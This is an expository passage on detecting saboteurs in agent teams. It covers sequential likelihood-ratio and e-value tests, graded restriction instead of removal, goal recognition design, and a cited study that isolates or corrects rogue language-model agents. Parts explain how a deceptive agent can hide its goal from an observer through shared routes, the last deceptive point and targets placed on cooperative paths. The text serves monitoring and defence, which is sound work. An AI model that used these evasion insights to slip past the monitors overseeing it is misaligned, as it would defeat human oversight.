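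Silently expelling an honest agent, by contrast, would probably have done little harm, because three agents can still analyse and vote. The detector was a separate small language model, and it expelled an agent for the rest of the game as soon as its estimated probability of an imposter exceeded 50%. False flags were also rare, with one in 796 turns of games without an imposter. At that rate, a 20-turn game has about a 2.5% chance of a wrongful expulsion.

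Removing an agent does much more harm in a team of specialists. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested language-model teams on multi-step questions, with a different agent responsible for each step. The teams completed 68% of their tasks when the researchers isolated the agents that their detector flagged, and 98% when they used the same detector but corrected the flagged agents instead. A task counted as completed even if the final answer was wrong, but attacks also succeeded less often with correction (5%) than with isolation (15%).

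The correction shifts the agent's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, towards their average for normal behaviour. The further they are from that average, the larger the shift. An observer that sees only actions can't do this, but it can still choose a milder response than removal, such as having a second teammate check the suspect's work or keeping the suspect away from boxes that only it can block.

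### When a graded response beats a single cut-off

Suppose the observer has to respond now. Removing an honest teammate causes a loss of 300, and leaving an adversary free causes a loss of 100. The observer can also restrict the suspect, which causes a loss of 10 if the suspect is honest and reduces the loss from 100 to 20 if it is adversarial.

| Probability of an adversary | Leave alone | Restrict | Remove |
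|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **5** | 10.5 | 285 |
| 49% | 49 | **14.9** | 153 |
| 75% | 75 | **17.5** | 75 |
| 97% | 97 | 19.7 | **9** |

If the observer could only leave the suspect alone or remove it, removal would become the better choice once the probability that the suspect is adversarial passed 75%. At that point, each option has an expected loss of 75, while restriction has less than a quarter of that. Restriction has the lowest expected loss between 11% and 94%, a range that includes the 49% at which the original 1% test accuses.

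A milder response is not always worth having. Write L for the cost of removing an honest teammate, H for the harm done by a free adversary, r for what restriction costs an honest teammate, and m for the harm that an adversary still does under it. Restriction has its best chance at p = L/(L + H), where leaving and removing cost the same. Comparing the costs at that point shows that restriction is useful only if

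r/L + m/H < 1

In the example, the left side is 10/300 + 20/100, or 0.23. If a restriction does half as much damage to an honest teammate as removal does and stops only 40% of an adversary's harm, the left side is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the observer should never use that restriction.

Graded responses let the observer act much sooner when adversaries are rare. From a prior of 1%, reaching a posterior of 11% takes 2.5 nats of evidence, which the mild saboteur supplies in about 24 actions on average. Reaching the single cut-off at 75% takes about 54 actions, and reaching the removal threshold at 94% takes about 69. The observer can therefore respond about 30 actions sooner than with the single cut-off, while still requiring more evidence before removing anyone. However, up to 8% of honest teammates will face a restriction at some point, which is tolerable only if the observer lifts it when later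 evidence favors the teammate.

When acting has little downside, the best threshold for acting can be low. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's ten-period example, the best rule launches a new feature at a likelihood ratio of 0.42, even though the data then favour "no effect" by more than two to one.

Restriction also changes the test that follows. A restricted saboteur does less harm per action, so the observer can watch for longer with the same total harm, but the saboteur may have fewer opportunities to reveal itself. If a restriction cuts the harm per action by 80% and halves the evidence rate, the expected harm before a verdict still falls by 60%. If it removes every situation in which cooperative and adversarial teammates would act differently, the observer learns nothing more and the restriction never ends.

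### Whether to trust a prior

The case for using a prior is that the base rate of sabotage helps predict whether a teammate is adversarial. An observer that ignores the base rate will treat the same four harmful actions equally seriously whether sabotage is common in the team or almost never happens. In some games, the rules fix the number of impostors, which gives the observer a prior.

Outside games, someone has to estimate the share of teammates who are adversarial, and a wrong estimate shifts every decision in the same direction. Suppose the observer believes that 10% are adversarial when the truth is 1%. It still waits for a posterior of 95%, but its sum starts 2.4 nats too high. As a result, it makes about eleven times as many false accusations as it would with the correct estimate, and 37% of the teammates it accuses are innocent. If it assumes 0.1% instead, it needs about 88 actions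 to detect the mild saboteur rather than 67, which lengthens the delay by less than a third.

It is also easy to overestimate how common adversaries are. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated a company that estimates how often its changes work using only the past experiments that looked successful. The estimate was near 100%, but the true figure was 30%. An observer that estimates the share of adversaries only from its records of suspicious teammates would make the same mistake.

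Alternatively, an observer can limit false accusations without a prior by accusing only when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α. This keeps its false accusation rate at or below α, whether adversaries are common, rare or absent. The bound follows from Ville's inequality, which applies because an honest teammate's actions leave the ratio unchanged on average. In the mild example, an honest teammate's action is harmful with probability 0.2, which multiplies the ratio by 2, and helpful with probability 0.8, which multiplies it by 0.75. The average factor is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

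The guarantee does not require independent actions either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a version for monitoring deployed agents that requires only a cap on the probability that a sound agent causes a harmful event, given everything that has happened so far. With a cap of 20%, an honest teammate that errs 10% of the time is even safer from false accusation, because its average factor is 0.875. If it errs 25% of the time, its average factor is 1.06 and the guarantee no longer applies.

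A poor guess about the alternative hypothesis also does not put cooperative teammates at greater risk of false accusation. When Schultzberg and Frånberg halved the effect size they assumed in their test, the false positive rate stayed at 1.9%, well within the 5% limit, but the average sample grew from 502 to 560 observations.

A limit on α, the probability of accusing an honest teammate, restricts how many honest teammates are accused, but it doesn't determine how likely a particular accused teammate is to be guilty. In a team with no adversaries, every accusation is false, however small α is. To judge whether its accusations are likely to be correct, an observer also needs the base rate, which is the proportion of teammates who are adversarial.

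The testing agent can use a cautious lower bound on the share of teammates who are adversarial. Suppose it is confident only that the share is at least one in 1,000. Setting α at about 0.00005 keeps at least 95% of its accusations correct for any share above that bound. If the true share is 1%, this caution lets each mild saboteur take about 21 extra actions before being accused, and over those actions the saboteur does roughly four more harmful things than an honest teammate would.

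## Why early actions often say little about the goal

The delays calculated so far are for a suspect who chooses between helping and harming at every step. But teammates also spend a lot of time on actions that serve either purpose. An honest robot and a saboteur both have to cross the grid, open doors and walk around obstacles before they do anything that distinguishes them.

Actions like these are goal-ambiguous, like waiting beside the box in the first example. Where both kinds of teammate prefer the same actions by the same margins, every likelihood ratio is 1 for any κ, so watching them for longer adds nothing to the sum.

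If both rewards favour the same action but not equally strongly, the ratio is close to 1 but not exactly 1. Suppose a cooperative teammate steps forward 90% of the time and an adversary, slightly keener to arrive, does so 95% of the time. Each action provides an average of 0.017 nats of evidence, so the observer would need about 250 steps to collect the 4.18 nats required for error rates of 1% and 5%. Even then, the observer could easily be wrong, because a cooperative teammate with a slightly higher κ would also step forward 95% of the time.

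Early actions can also fit several goals in tasks that involve no walking. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes how to infer goals from landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. Both RED and BED need the E on top of the D, so an observer who sees the agent put it there has evidence against SAD but still can't tell RED from BED. The method therefore gives the most weight to landmarks that belong to a single goal.

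### A corridor that leads to both goals

Suppose a corridor 20 cells long ends in a fork. One branch leads to boxes the team wants to collect, and the other leads to a lever that permanently jams the loading door. The boxes and the lever are equally far from the fork, and the boxes are worth as much to a cooperator as the lever is to a saboteur.

Each step along the corridor brings a cooperative or an adversarial teammate equally close to its goal, so the sum of the log-likelihood ratios stays at zero, even after 20 steps. Both kinds of teammate are equally likely to stop or turn back by mistake, so these actions, though they may look suspicious, also leave the sum unchanged and only make the walk longer.

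Suppose that after the fork the suspect faces the same choices as in the fully opposed example, where a cooperator helps 80% of the time and an adversary 20%. The 6.5-action test begins only after the 20 actions before the fork, so the observer reaches a verdict on an adversary after about 26.5 actions. Changing the thresholds affects only the last 6.5 actions.

### When the harm comes first

Now suppose the observer sees only three actions after the fork before the suspect can do irreversible harm. Three actions by an adversary provide an average of 3 × 0.83 = 2.50 nats, well short of the 4.18 that any test requires. No choice of thresholds can therefore meet both error targets in time.

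With three actions to go on, the observer can choose between these rules:

| Accuse if the suspect does harm | Cooperators accused | Adversaries missed |
|---|---|---|
| three times | 0.8% | 49% |
| at least twice | 10% | 10% |
| at least once | 49% | 0.8% |

An observer that insists on accusing no more than 1% of cooperators will miss about half of all adversaries.

The harm would have to come late enough for the observer to see ten actions first, as many as in the fixed-length test of this suspect. Dividing the 4.18-nat requirement by 0.83 gives just over five actions, but that requirement concerns the average length of a test, and a deadline cuts off the tests that run long. With nine actions, even the best rule that accuses 1% of cooperators misses 5.8% of adversaries. With ten, the observer can meet both targets and still stop early once the remaining actions can't change the verdict.

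### Worst-case distinctiveness

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) define the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of an environment as the greatest number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. This is the length of the longest non-distinctive sequence of actions, meaning one that begins an optimal plan for at least two different goals. The definition assumes that agents plan optimally, that actions have predictable outcomes and that the observer sees everything.

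In the long corridor, the wcd is 20. Keren and colleagues describe an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the wcd is 4.

Keren and colleagues plan for two agents at once, each with its own goal, because listing every optimal plan would take too long in a large environment. They give the agents a small discount on every step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so both agents still take shortest routes, but they stay together for as long as those routes allow. The wcd is the number of steps they take before they part.

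The wcd describes the worst case, while the evidence rate is an average. If the airport hall is open and each gate is four steps ahead and two to the side, there are 15 shortest routes to each gate, and only one goes straight ahead for all four steps before turning. A passenger who picks one of the 15 at random takes 1.3 steps on average before turning. Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, come closer to an average by treating the outcomes of actions as random and calculating the expected wcd.

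The first revealing step also counts differently under the two measures. If agents always plan optimally, one step off the shared route proves which goal they have, because an agent with the other goal would never take it. A noisily rational suspect takes every action with some probability under both hypotheses, so a single harmful action after the fork adds 1.39 nats of evidence but is not proof. An environment with a wcd of zero can therefore still require a long test. For example, the mild saboteur's first action already provides evidence, but exposing the saboteur takes 40 actions.

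### Detours and the last deceptive point

Real agents don't always take the shortest route. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, give each agent a budget of extra steps and consider every plan that stays within it. A larger budget allows more plans, so it can never lower the wcd, and in all four of their test domains the wcd rose steadily with the budget. They also study "bounded deception", in which only agents heading for one sensitive goal have a budget. Such an agent follows a shortest path to some other goal for as long as its budget allows.

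Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) report in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* that a budget of two extra steps raises the wcd in the airport from 4 to 6. A passenger can walk straight to the far side, take one step towards the wrong gate and come back. After these six steps, both gates are still two steps away, and the passenger can reach either within the budget.

*Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) instead limits the number of suboptimal actions. People may not fit either kind of limit. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024), 200 people steered through 6×6 grids. The assumption that everyone takes the shortest path correctly predicted 71% of the moves in the test data, while a neural network trained on other participants' moves predicted 84%. The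 paper therefore computes the wcd from whichever model of behaviour fits best.

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) introduces a measure that describes a single path instead of a whole environment. An observer ranks the possible goals by how much closer the agent has come to each since it set out. A step is deceptive if some other goal looks at least as probable as the real one. The last deceptive point is the last such step on the path. After that step, the real goal looks the most probable until the agent arrives.

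Masters and Sardina locate this point by how much of the distance to the real goal the agent has covered, so an agent gains nothing by walking in circles around a decoy. They also work out how near to its goal an agent can get before it gives itself away. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. No step can be deceptive once the agent is closer to its real goal than

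r = (c + a − b) / 2

In the open airport hall, a and b are both 6 and c is 4, so r is 2. A passenger can hide which gate they are heading for until they are two steps away from it. By then they have taken four of the six steps, and the wcd is also four.

The formula also implies that the worst place for anything a saboteur might want to break is on the route a cooperative teammate would take. If the lever is on the way to the boxes, then b = a + c and r = 0, so a saboteur can walk all the way to the lever while looking like a teammate heading for the boxes.

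Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of path on 50 problems from video game maps, each with three decoy goals. The shortest paths had an average cost of 215.9. Paths that stayed deceptive all the way to the radius r averaged 248.7, only 15% more. Even when agents took the shortest path, their goal was often unclear early on. The real goal did not yet look the most probable on 78% of these paths a tenth of the way to the radius, and on 40% halfway there.

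The last deceptive point comes earlier than an accusation would. It is where the real goal starts to look more likely than any decoy, which can happen on very slight evidence. The observer must then keep watching until the summed evidence reaches the threshold for an accusation. Masters and Sardina also assume that the observer doesn't expect deception. A person who saw the agent reach a decoy and walk on would know at once that the decoy was not the real goal, but their automated observer would not.

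### One informative action in five

In the corridor, all the ambiguous actions come first. More often, a suspect's routine actions are mixed with real choices between helping and harming. If only one action in five gives the mild saboteur such a choice, the evidence rate drops from 0.105 to 0.021 nats per action. Exposing the saboteur then takes about 200 actions instead of 40, and clearing an honest teammate takes about 160 instead of 32.

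This dilution delays the verdict but doesn't increase the damage, because the saboteur can do harm only when it has a choice, and it still has about 40 choices before the verdict. The delay matters more if watching takes a lot of resources or the game is short. A game of 100 actions contains only 20 real choices, which supply 2.1 nats of evidence, half of what the observer needs.

Small modelling errors also add up over a long run of routine actions. Suppose neither honest teammates nor saboteurs ever stray from the path during routine work, but the observer believes that honest teammates stray 3% of the time and saboteurs never do. Each ordinary step then adds 0.03 nats to the sum in favour of sabotage. After 150 steps, the error totals 4.57 nats, which is enough to accuse a teammate that has only followed the path.

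The observer is safer ignoring any state in which it expects the two policies to be nearly the same. Ignoring an action leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, which can't raise the false accusation rate as long as the observer decides to ignore the state before seeing what the suspect does there.

### Choosing what to watch

An observer can also create informative states by asking the suspect for help, leaving something unguarded or moving a box, and then seeing what the suspect does. Statisticians call this kind of problem the sequential design of experiments. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) describes an experimenter who decides after each result whether to continue and, if so, which experiment to run next. Wald's test is the special case with only one experiment available.

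Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) gives the best-known procedure. At each step, the experimenter finds the hypothesis that best fits the results so far, assumes it is true, and picks the experiment that would separate it fastest from its closest rival. With two hypotheses about a teammate, the observer chooses the action that maximises the evidence rate when the sum is positive. When the sum is negative, it chooses the action that would make a cooperative suspect's sum fall fastest.

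These two aims can call for different probes, as in this made-up example:

| Probe | Response | Cooperator | Adversary | Evidence rate, adversarial suspect | Rate of fall, cooperative suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a box unguarded | Suspect spoils it | 1% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Ask for a costly favour | Suspect agrees | 30% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Leaving a box unguarded is the better way to expose a saboteur, because a cooperator hardly ever spoils the box, while asking for a favour is the better way to identify a cooperator, because a saboteur hardly ever agrees. Chernoff's procedure uses the first test when the teammate looks like a saboteur and the second when the teammate looks like a cooperator.

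Chernoff proved that the procedure is asymptotically optimal for a finite number of hypotheses, meaning its average delay approaches the shortest possible as the error targets get stricter. Albert (1961) extended the result to infinitely many hypotheses in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*. Chernoff's proof assumes that every experiment can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, and goal-ambiguous actions violate that assumption. An observer with three or more hypotheses could then favor a wrong one and keep repeating a probe that never corrects the mistake. The procedure in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) avoids this by occasionally choosing an experiment at random.

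### What probing costs the team

Chernoff's procedure does not account for the resources an experiment uses. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) shows the effect for an observer that can check any number of processes for faults at each step. The procedure always checks all of them, so it finishes quickly but uses a lot of resources. An observer using the procedure in a team would similarly probe its teammate at every opportunity, even when the probes interfered with the team's work.

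Suppose that each action spent waiting costs c, that a probe costs an extra k in lost work, and that probing multiplies the evidence rate by m. The test then takes 1/m as many actions, each costing c + k instead of c, so probing is worthwhile if

m > 1 + k/c

When one action in five is informative, a probe that made every action a real choice would make m equal to 5. The probe would be worthwhile if the lost work was less than four times as bad as spending an action waiting.

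Most probes are used on honest teammates. If 1% of teammates are adversarial, there are 99 honest ones for each mild saboteur. Clearing all 99 takes about 3,200 probes, compared with about 40 to expose the saboteur.

The observer can probe less by watching passively at first and probing only once the summed log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.3 nats, a likelihood ratio of ten. Fewer than 10% of honest teammates ever reach that threshold. With this plan, the observer needs about 120 actions on average to expose the mild saboteur, compared with 200 if it never probes and 40 if it always does.

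Sometimes it isn't worth giving up any reward for information. Chernoff discusses a gambler who knows the winning rates of two slot machines but not which machine has which rate. To win as often as possible, the gambler should always play the machine that currently looks better, and never play the other one just to learn more.

### Changing the environment

Before anyone starts work, the designer of an environment can make goals easier to recognise. In the airport, one barrier in front of the entrance forces passengers to turn left or right immediately. This lowers the wcd from 4 to 0 without making either gate farther away.

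The 2014 paper by Keren and colleagues describes a search for such changes. The search looks for the smallest set of actions to forbid that lowers the wcd as far as possible without lengthening the shortest route to any goal. Forbidding an action can help only if it is part of the longest shared route, so the search skips all the others.

| Test domain | Problems where the search finished | Problems where it lowered the wcd |
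|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 95% | 21% |
| Grid with keys and locks (IPC-Grid+) | 85% | 47% |
| Logistics | 86% | 14% |
| Stacking lettered blocks | 63% | 9% |

In grid navigation, the search nearly always finished, so most of those problems had no acceptable change. The 20-cell corridor has the same difficulty because it is the only way in, and blocking any part of it would cut off the boxes as well as the lever.

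A designer can give the suspect more choices instead. Suppose the team leaves seven light boxes along the corridor, and a cooperator stops to load each one with probability 0.8, while an adversary does so with probability 0.2. With the three actions after the fork, this gives the observer ten informative choices before the harm, exactly as many as it needs. The boxes add little work because loading them is the team's job anyway. For perfect planners, the wcd falls from 20 to the number of steps before the first box, but an observer of noisy teammates still needs all ten choices.

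The single barrier no longer helps if a passenger has a budget of two extra steps, because they can turn towards the wrong gate at the barrier and still reach the right one in time. Keren and colleagues need three barriers to bring the wcd back to 0. They also treat sensors as part of the design. If the observer can't see the cells next to the entrance, a passenger can take one step unnoticed even with the barrier in place. A sensor beside the entrance prevents this.

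Kasumba and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of a grid layout and used it to choose up to 20 changes to each of 30 grids. Another 200 participants walked through either the original or the altered grids. An inference algorithm that saw only the first part of each route identified people's goals most accurately in the grids designed around a learned model of human movement. It was less accurate in grids that the same method had designed for people who always take the shortest path.

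The participants had no reason to hide where they were going, and Keren and colleagues likewise assume that agents ignore the observer. A saboteur could exploit the new layout. Masters and Sardina point out that lowering the wcd can make deception easier, because an agent heading for a decoy becomes convincing sooner. In the altered airport, a passenger's first step towards the wrong gate is enough to mislead an observer who expects everyone to take the shortest route.

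## When the adversary's policy is unknown

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows how an adversary would act. Often it knows only how a cooperative teammate acts, and a wrong guess about the adversary can severely weaken the test. Suppose an observer expects full opposition, meaning harm 80% of the time, and accuses a suspect when the likelihood ratio reaches 100. As before, an accusation requires four more harmful actions than helpful ones. The mild saboteur does harm only 40% of the time, so its ratio tends to fall. Even if the observer watches indefinitely, the chance that it accuses this saboteur is only (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20%.

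### Betting against the cooperative hypothesis

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) treats evidence against a hypothesis as money won by betting against it. Before each of the suspect's actions, the observer buys tickets that cost one unit each and pay an amount that depends on the action. A ticket's payoff is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the suspect is cooperative. A payoff with these two properties is called an e-value. The observer starts with one unit and spends all its wealth on tickets each time, so its wealth is the running product of the payoffs.

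Likelihood ratios are e-values. The table shows the tickets that two guesses about the adversary's policy produce, and how fast the observer's log wealth grows with each.

| Guess about the adversary | Payoff if harmful | Payoff if helpful | Growth per action, mild saboteur | Growth per action, fully opposed suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.75 | +0.105 | +0.50 |
| Fully opposed | 4 | 0.25 | −0.28 | +0.83 |

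Both tickets are fair against a cooperative teammate, who does harm 20% of the time, because each pays 1 on average. When a ticket's guess about the adversary's policy is right, no other ticket makes log wealth grow faster on average, and the growth equals the evidence rate. The ticket for a mild saboteur also makes money against a fully opposed teammate, at 60% of the best rate, but the ticket for full opposition loses money against a mild saboteur.

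Ville's inequality, which limited false accusations for a single likelihood ratio, also applies to the wealth from these bets. If the teammate is cooperative, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the observer stops and accuses as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α. No stopping rule makes a fair or losing game profitable on average, so the observer's expected wealth at stopping is at most 1. Its wealth is at least 1/α whenever it accuses, so the probability of an accusation times 1/α can't exceed 1. The observer may check its wealth after every action and even change its bet, provided it chooses each ticket before seeing the action. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that Wald's approach, by contrast, fixes a particular stopping rule in advance.

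The 1/α threshold keeps the rate of false accusations at or below α however long the game lasts. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an observer can sometimes use a lower threshold if it decides in advance when to stop. With the ticket for full opposition, 1.6% of cooperators eventually reach a wealth of 64, which is too many if α is 1%. Only 0.8% reach it within four actions, so an observer certain to stop by then can accuse at 64 instead of 100. By the fifth action 1.2% have reached it, so the guarantee no longer holds.

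### Several suspects and a limit on the delay

Gauthier and colleagues apply this method to stochastic games, in which the players' actions affect which state comes next. Each suspect has its own wealth score, the product of the likelihood ratios π1(a | s) / π0(a | s) of its actions so far. With n suspects, the observer accuses anyone whose score reaches n/α. Each honest suspect then has at most an α/n chance of ever being accused, so the chance of accusing any honest suspect is at most α. For four suspects and α = 0.01, the threshold is 400. A threshold of 100 could raise the chance of accusing at least one honest suspect to about 4%. If the rules guarantee exactly one impostor, only three suspects are honest, so a threshold of 300 is enough.

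The delay depends on the state-averaged evidence rate

D̄ = Σ μ(s) D(s), summed over the states s

where D(s) is the evidence rate in state s and μ(s) is the share of time that play under the adversarial policy spends there in the long run. For a threshold b, the expected number of actions before the observer accuses an adversary is at most

(log b + C) / D̄

C is the largest log-likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign, that any single action can have. It allows for overshoot.

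The theorem has three conditions. First, play must be ergodic, meaning that it can get from any state to any other and doesn't follow a fixed cycle. This ensures that the shares μ(s) exist and don't depend on where the game began. Second, the starting state must be drawn at random from those shares. Third, a cooperative teammate must have some chance of taking every action the adversary might take. Otherwise C is infinite, because an action that a cooperative teammate would never take proves that the teammate is adversarial.

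With four suspects and the mild saboteur, log b is log 400, or 5.99, and C is log 2, or 0.69. The evidence rate is 0.105, so the expected delay is at most about 64 actions. With a single suspect the limit is about 51, so the three extra suspects raise it by only about 13 actions.

The proof also assumes that each new state is drawn independently from the long-run shares, which is true of few games. For example, a game might have two rooms, one where the mild saboteur faces its usual choice and one where every action is goal-ambiguous. If the suspect changes rooms once in 1,000 actions on average, it spends half its time in each room in the long run, and the formula limits the average delay to about 128 actions. But half of all games start in the goal-ambiguous room, where the suspect stays for an average of 1,000 actions, so the true average delay is more than 500.

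*Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Wald's identity that includes the missing term. The term compares how much more evidence than average the observer can expect after the starting state with how much more it can expect after the stopping state. It disappears if every state has the same evidence rate, so the limit of 64 actions still holds in that case.

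The threshold n/α is hard to reach when there are many suspects. Gauthier and colleagues also describe a more lenient rule, which finds the largest k for which at least k suspects have scores of n/(kα) or more, and accuses those suspects. In a team of four, it can accuse two suspects who have each reached 200. The rule keeps the expected share of honest teammates among the accused to at most α, counting the share as zero when nobody is accused. In a team with no adversaries, this means that the chance of any accusation is at most α.

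### Spreading the bet over many adversaries

An observer that can't tell which adversarial policy to expect can divide its initial stake among several candidates. It gives candidate k a share w_k, bets that share as if the candidate were right, and adds up the results:

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + …

If the teammate is cooperative, the expected next value of each term w_k M_k equals its current value. The same is true of their sum M, so the threshold b doesn't change. If the teammate is an adversary following candidate policy k, the observer accuses it by the time M_k reaches b/w_k, because M is always at least w_k M_k. This requires at most log(1/w_k) nats more evidence than testing for candidate k alone.

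With ten equally weighted candidate policies, the test needs 2.3 nats of extra evidence, or about 22 extra actions against the mild saboteur. With a hundred equally weighted candidates, it needs 44 extra actions. The table gives upper limits on the average delay for the same four suspects at α = 0.01.

| What the observer bets on | Actions to accuse the mild saboteur, at most |
|---|---|
| The mild saboteur's policy alone | 64 |
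| Mild and fully opposed, half the stake each | 71 |
| Ten candidates, including the right one | 86 |
| Harm rates of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% | 98 |
| Mild and fully opposed, dividing the money equally again after every action | 301 |

The list of harm rates doesn't include the saboteur's true rate of 40%, but a bet on 50% still gains 0.085 nats per action, about four-fifths of the highest possible gain.

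The last row shows the mistake of dividing the money equally again after every action, which keeps moving winnings from the successful bet to the failing one. This is the same as betting on a single adversary that does harm 60% of the time, and it lowers the evidence rate to 0.024. If the observer divides its money only once, the money accumulates on whichever candidate predicts best.

The error guarantee holds for any choice of weights, as *Optimal E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) notes, so although the weights look like a Bayesian prior, a poor choice only makes the test slower.

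The observer can also estimate the adversary's policy from the actions seen so far. Fischer and Ramdas describe this "predictable plugin", which sets each bet using only earlier actions. In their simulations, it needed more observations than a test that was given the alternative. Including the current action in the estimate would invalidate the guarantee. After one harmful action, the best-fitting policy does harm every time, which gives a payoff of 1/0.2 = 5. After one helpful action, the best-fitting policy helps every time, which gives a payoff of 1/0.8 = 1.25. With a cooperative teammate, who does harm with probability 0.2, the observer would then receive 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2 on average for a ticket that cost 1.

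### Why these tests never clear anyone

These tests have an upper threshold but no lower one. The observer will eventually accuse an adversary whose policy is on the list, but it will keep watching an honest teammate forever. Low wealth doesn't show that a suspect is honest, because the observer may have bet on the wrong kind of sabotage. For example, an observer that bets on full opposition usually loses its wealth when the sabotage is mild.

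To clear teammates as well, Sethi and colleagues run a second test in parallel with the hypotheses swapped, so the observer bets against the teammate being adversarial. This test has to rule out every adversary of concern, and the one most like a cooperator takes longest. With a miss rate of 5%, ruling out the mild saboteur takes about 33 actions. Ruling out an adversary that does harm 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a cooperator, takes about 430. The observer therefore has to decide how much sabotage it will overlook before it can clear anyone.

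### Testing payoffs instead of policies

Gauthier and colleagues have another test that doesn't require either policy. It applies to repeated games, in which players face the same choices and payoffs every round. It checks whether play is at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could earn more on average by changing only its own strategy.

After each round, the observer takes each player and each action a′ that the player could have chosen, and calculates

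X = payoff received − payoff that a′ would have earned

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and X is the player's payoff minus what action a′ would have earned. Each bet multiplies the observer's wealth by 1 − λX, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.1, the bet multiplies wealth by 1.06 if the player earned 0.3 when a′ would have earned 0.9, and by 0.95 if the player earned 0.7 when a′ would have earned 0.2. At an equilibrium, X is at least zero on average, so the multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 and is therefore an e-value. The observer tracks wealth separately for each player-action pair and reports a departure from equilibrium when the wealth for any pair reaches the number of pairs divided by α.

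The right bet depends on η, the average amount the player could gain by switching. The best λ against the least favourable pattern of payoffs is η itself, which the observer doesn't know, so Gauthier and colleagues again spread the stake, this time evenly over all values of λ. They prove that the expected delay is at most

12[log b + log(4/η) + log(3/2)] / η²

This limit is very loose. In a game with two players, two actions each, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, it is about 41,000 rounds. In simulations of such a game, a version with λ fixed at 0.1 took about 775 rounds on average.

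The test does not require the observer to know the players' policies, but it does require knowing what payoffs other actions would have produced, which usually takes a model of the game. It also assumes that the players' choices in each round are an independent draw from the same distribution. In a game with changing states, the observer would need to know how the whole game would have gone after a different action, so Gauthier and colleagues return to comparing policies for these games.

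### When the accused are the wrong players

A departure from equilibrium doesn't show who caused it. Gauthier and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors with 20 players, each facing all the others. Fifteen chose each move with equal probability, as the equilibrium requires, and the other five played rock 60% of the time. The test mostly flagged the 15 who followed the equilibrium.

This is the correct result for a test of equilibrium. Because the population plays so much rock, a compliant player could raise its average payoff from 0.50 to 0.55 by always playing paper. A rock-heavy player would gain slightly less, because it faces only four other rock-heavy players. An observer that took the flags as evidence of adversarial play would remove the wrong players.

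Strict error control also slows detection in the game. With 60 player-action pairs and α = 0.2, the standard threshold took an average of 2,025 rounds to detect a departure, while the more lenient rule took 1,248. Using the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most suspicious pairs, and testing only those on later rounds, reduced the average to 802.

Comparing policies has a similar problem, because the alternative policy need not be hostile. In one of the paper's simulations, the "deviating" predator chases its prey instead of wandering at random. To test for hostility, the observer should bet only on policies that reduce the team's reward. Even then, a clumsy teammate's actions may fit those policies better than the cooperative one.

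The observer can guard against this by widening the cooperative hypothesis to include clumsy teammates. Ramdas and colleagues describe how to test such a range by playing a separate betting game against each honest policy and counting only the lowest wealth. Suppose an honest teammate may do harm by mistake anywhere from 10% to 30% of the time. The observer must then rule out the 30% rate before it accuses anyone. This lowers the evidence rate against the mild saboteur from 0.105 to 0.023 and, with four suspects, raises the limit on the average delay from 64 actions to about 278.

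### Testing one policy with no alternative

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first presented in 2015) tests only whether an agent follows one hypothesised policy. Its algorithm first computes three scores for how well a series of actions fits that policy. The first, z₁, is the average ratio of the probability of the action taken to the probability of the most likely action. In the running example, a helpful action scores 1 and a harmful one 0.25, so a cooperator averages 0.85 and a mild saboteur 0.70. The second, z₂, compares the probability of the action taken with the probabilities of actions the policy might have produced instead. The third, z₃, measures the overlap between the observed action frequencies and those the policy predicts.

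The algorithm also simulates a series of actions from the hypothesised policy. Its test statistic is the average gap between the scores of the real and simulated actions:

T = (1/t) Σ_τ Σ_k w_k [z_k(real actions up to τ) − z_k(simulated actions up to τ)]

where τ runs from 1 to t and w_k is the weight on score k. To find out which values of T are normal, the algorithm simulates N more series, calculates T for each as if it were real, and fits a bell curve that can lean to one side. The "p-value" is the height of this curve at the observed T divided by its height at the peak. The algorithm rejects the policy when the result is below 0.01.

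An ordinary p-value is the area in the tails of the curve. On a symmetrical bell curve, the height falls to 1% of the peak about three standard deviations from the centre, and only about 0.24% of results are that extreme. If the fitted curve is accurate and close to symmetrical, a single check is therefore stricter than an ordinary test at the 1% level.

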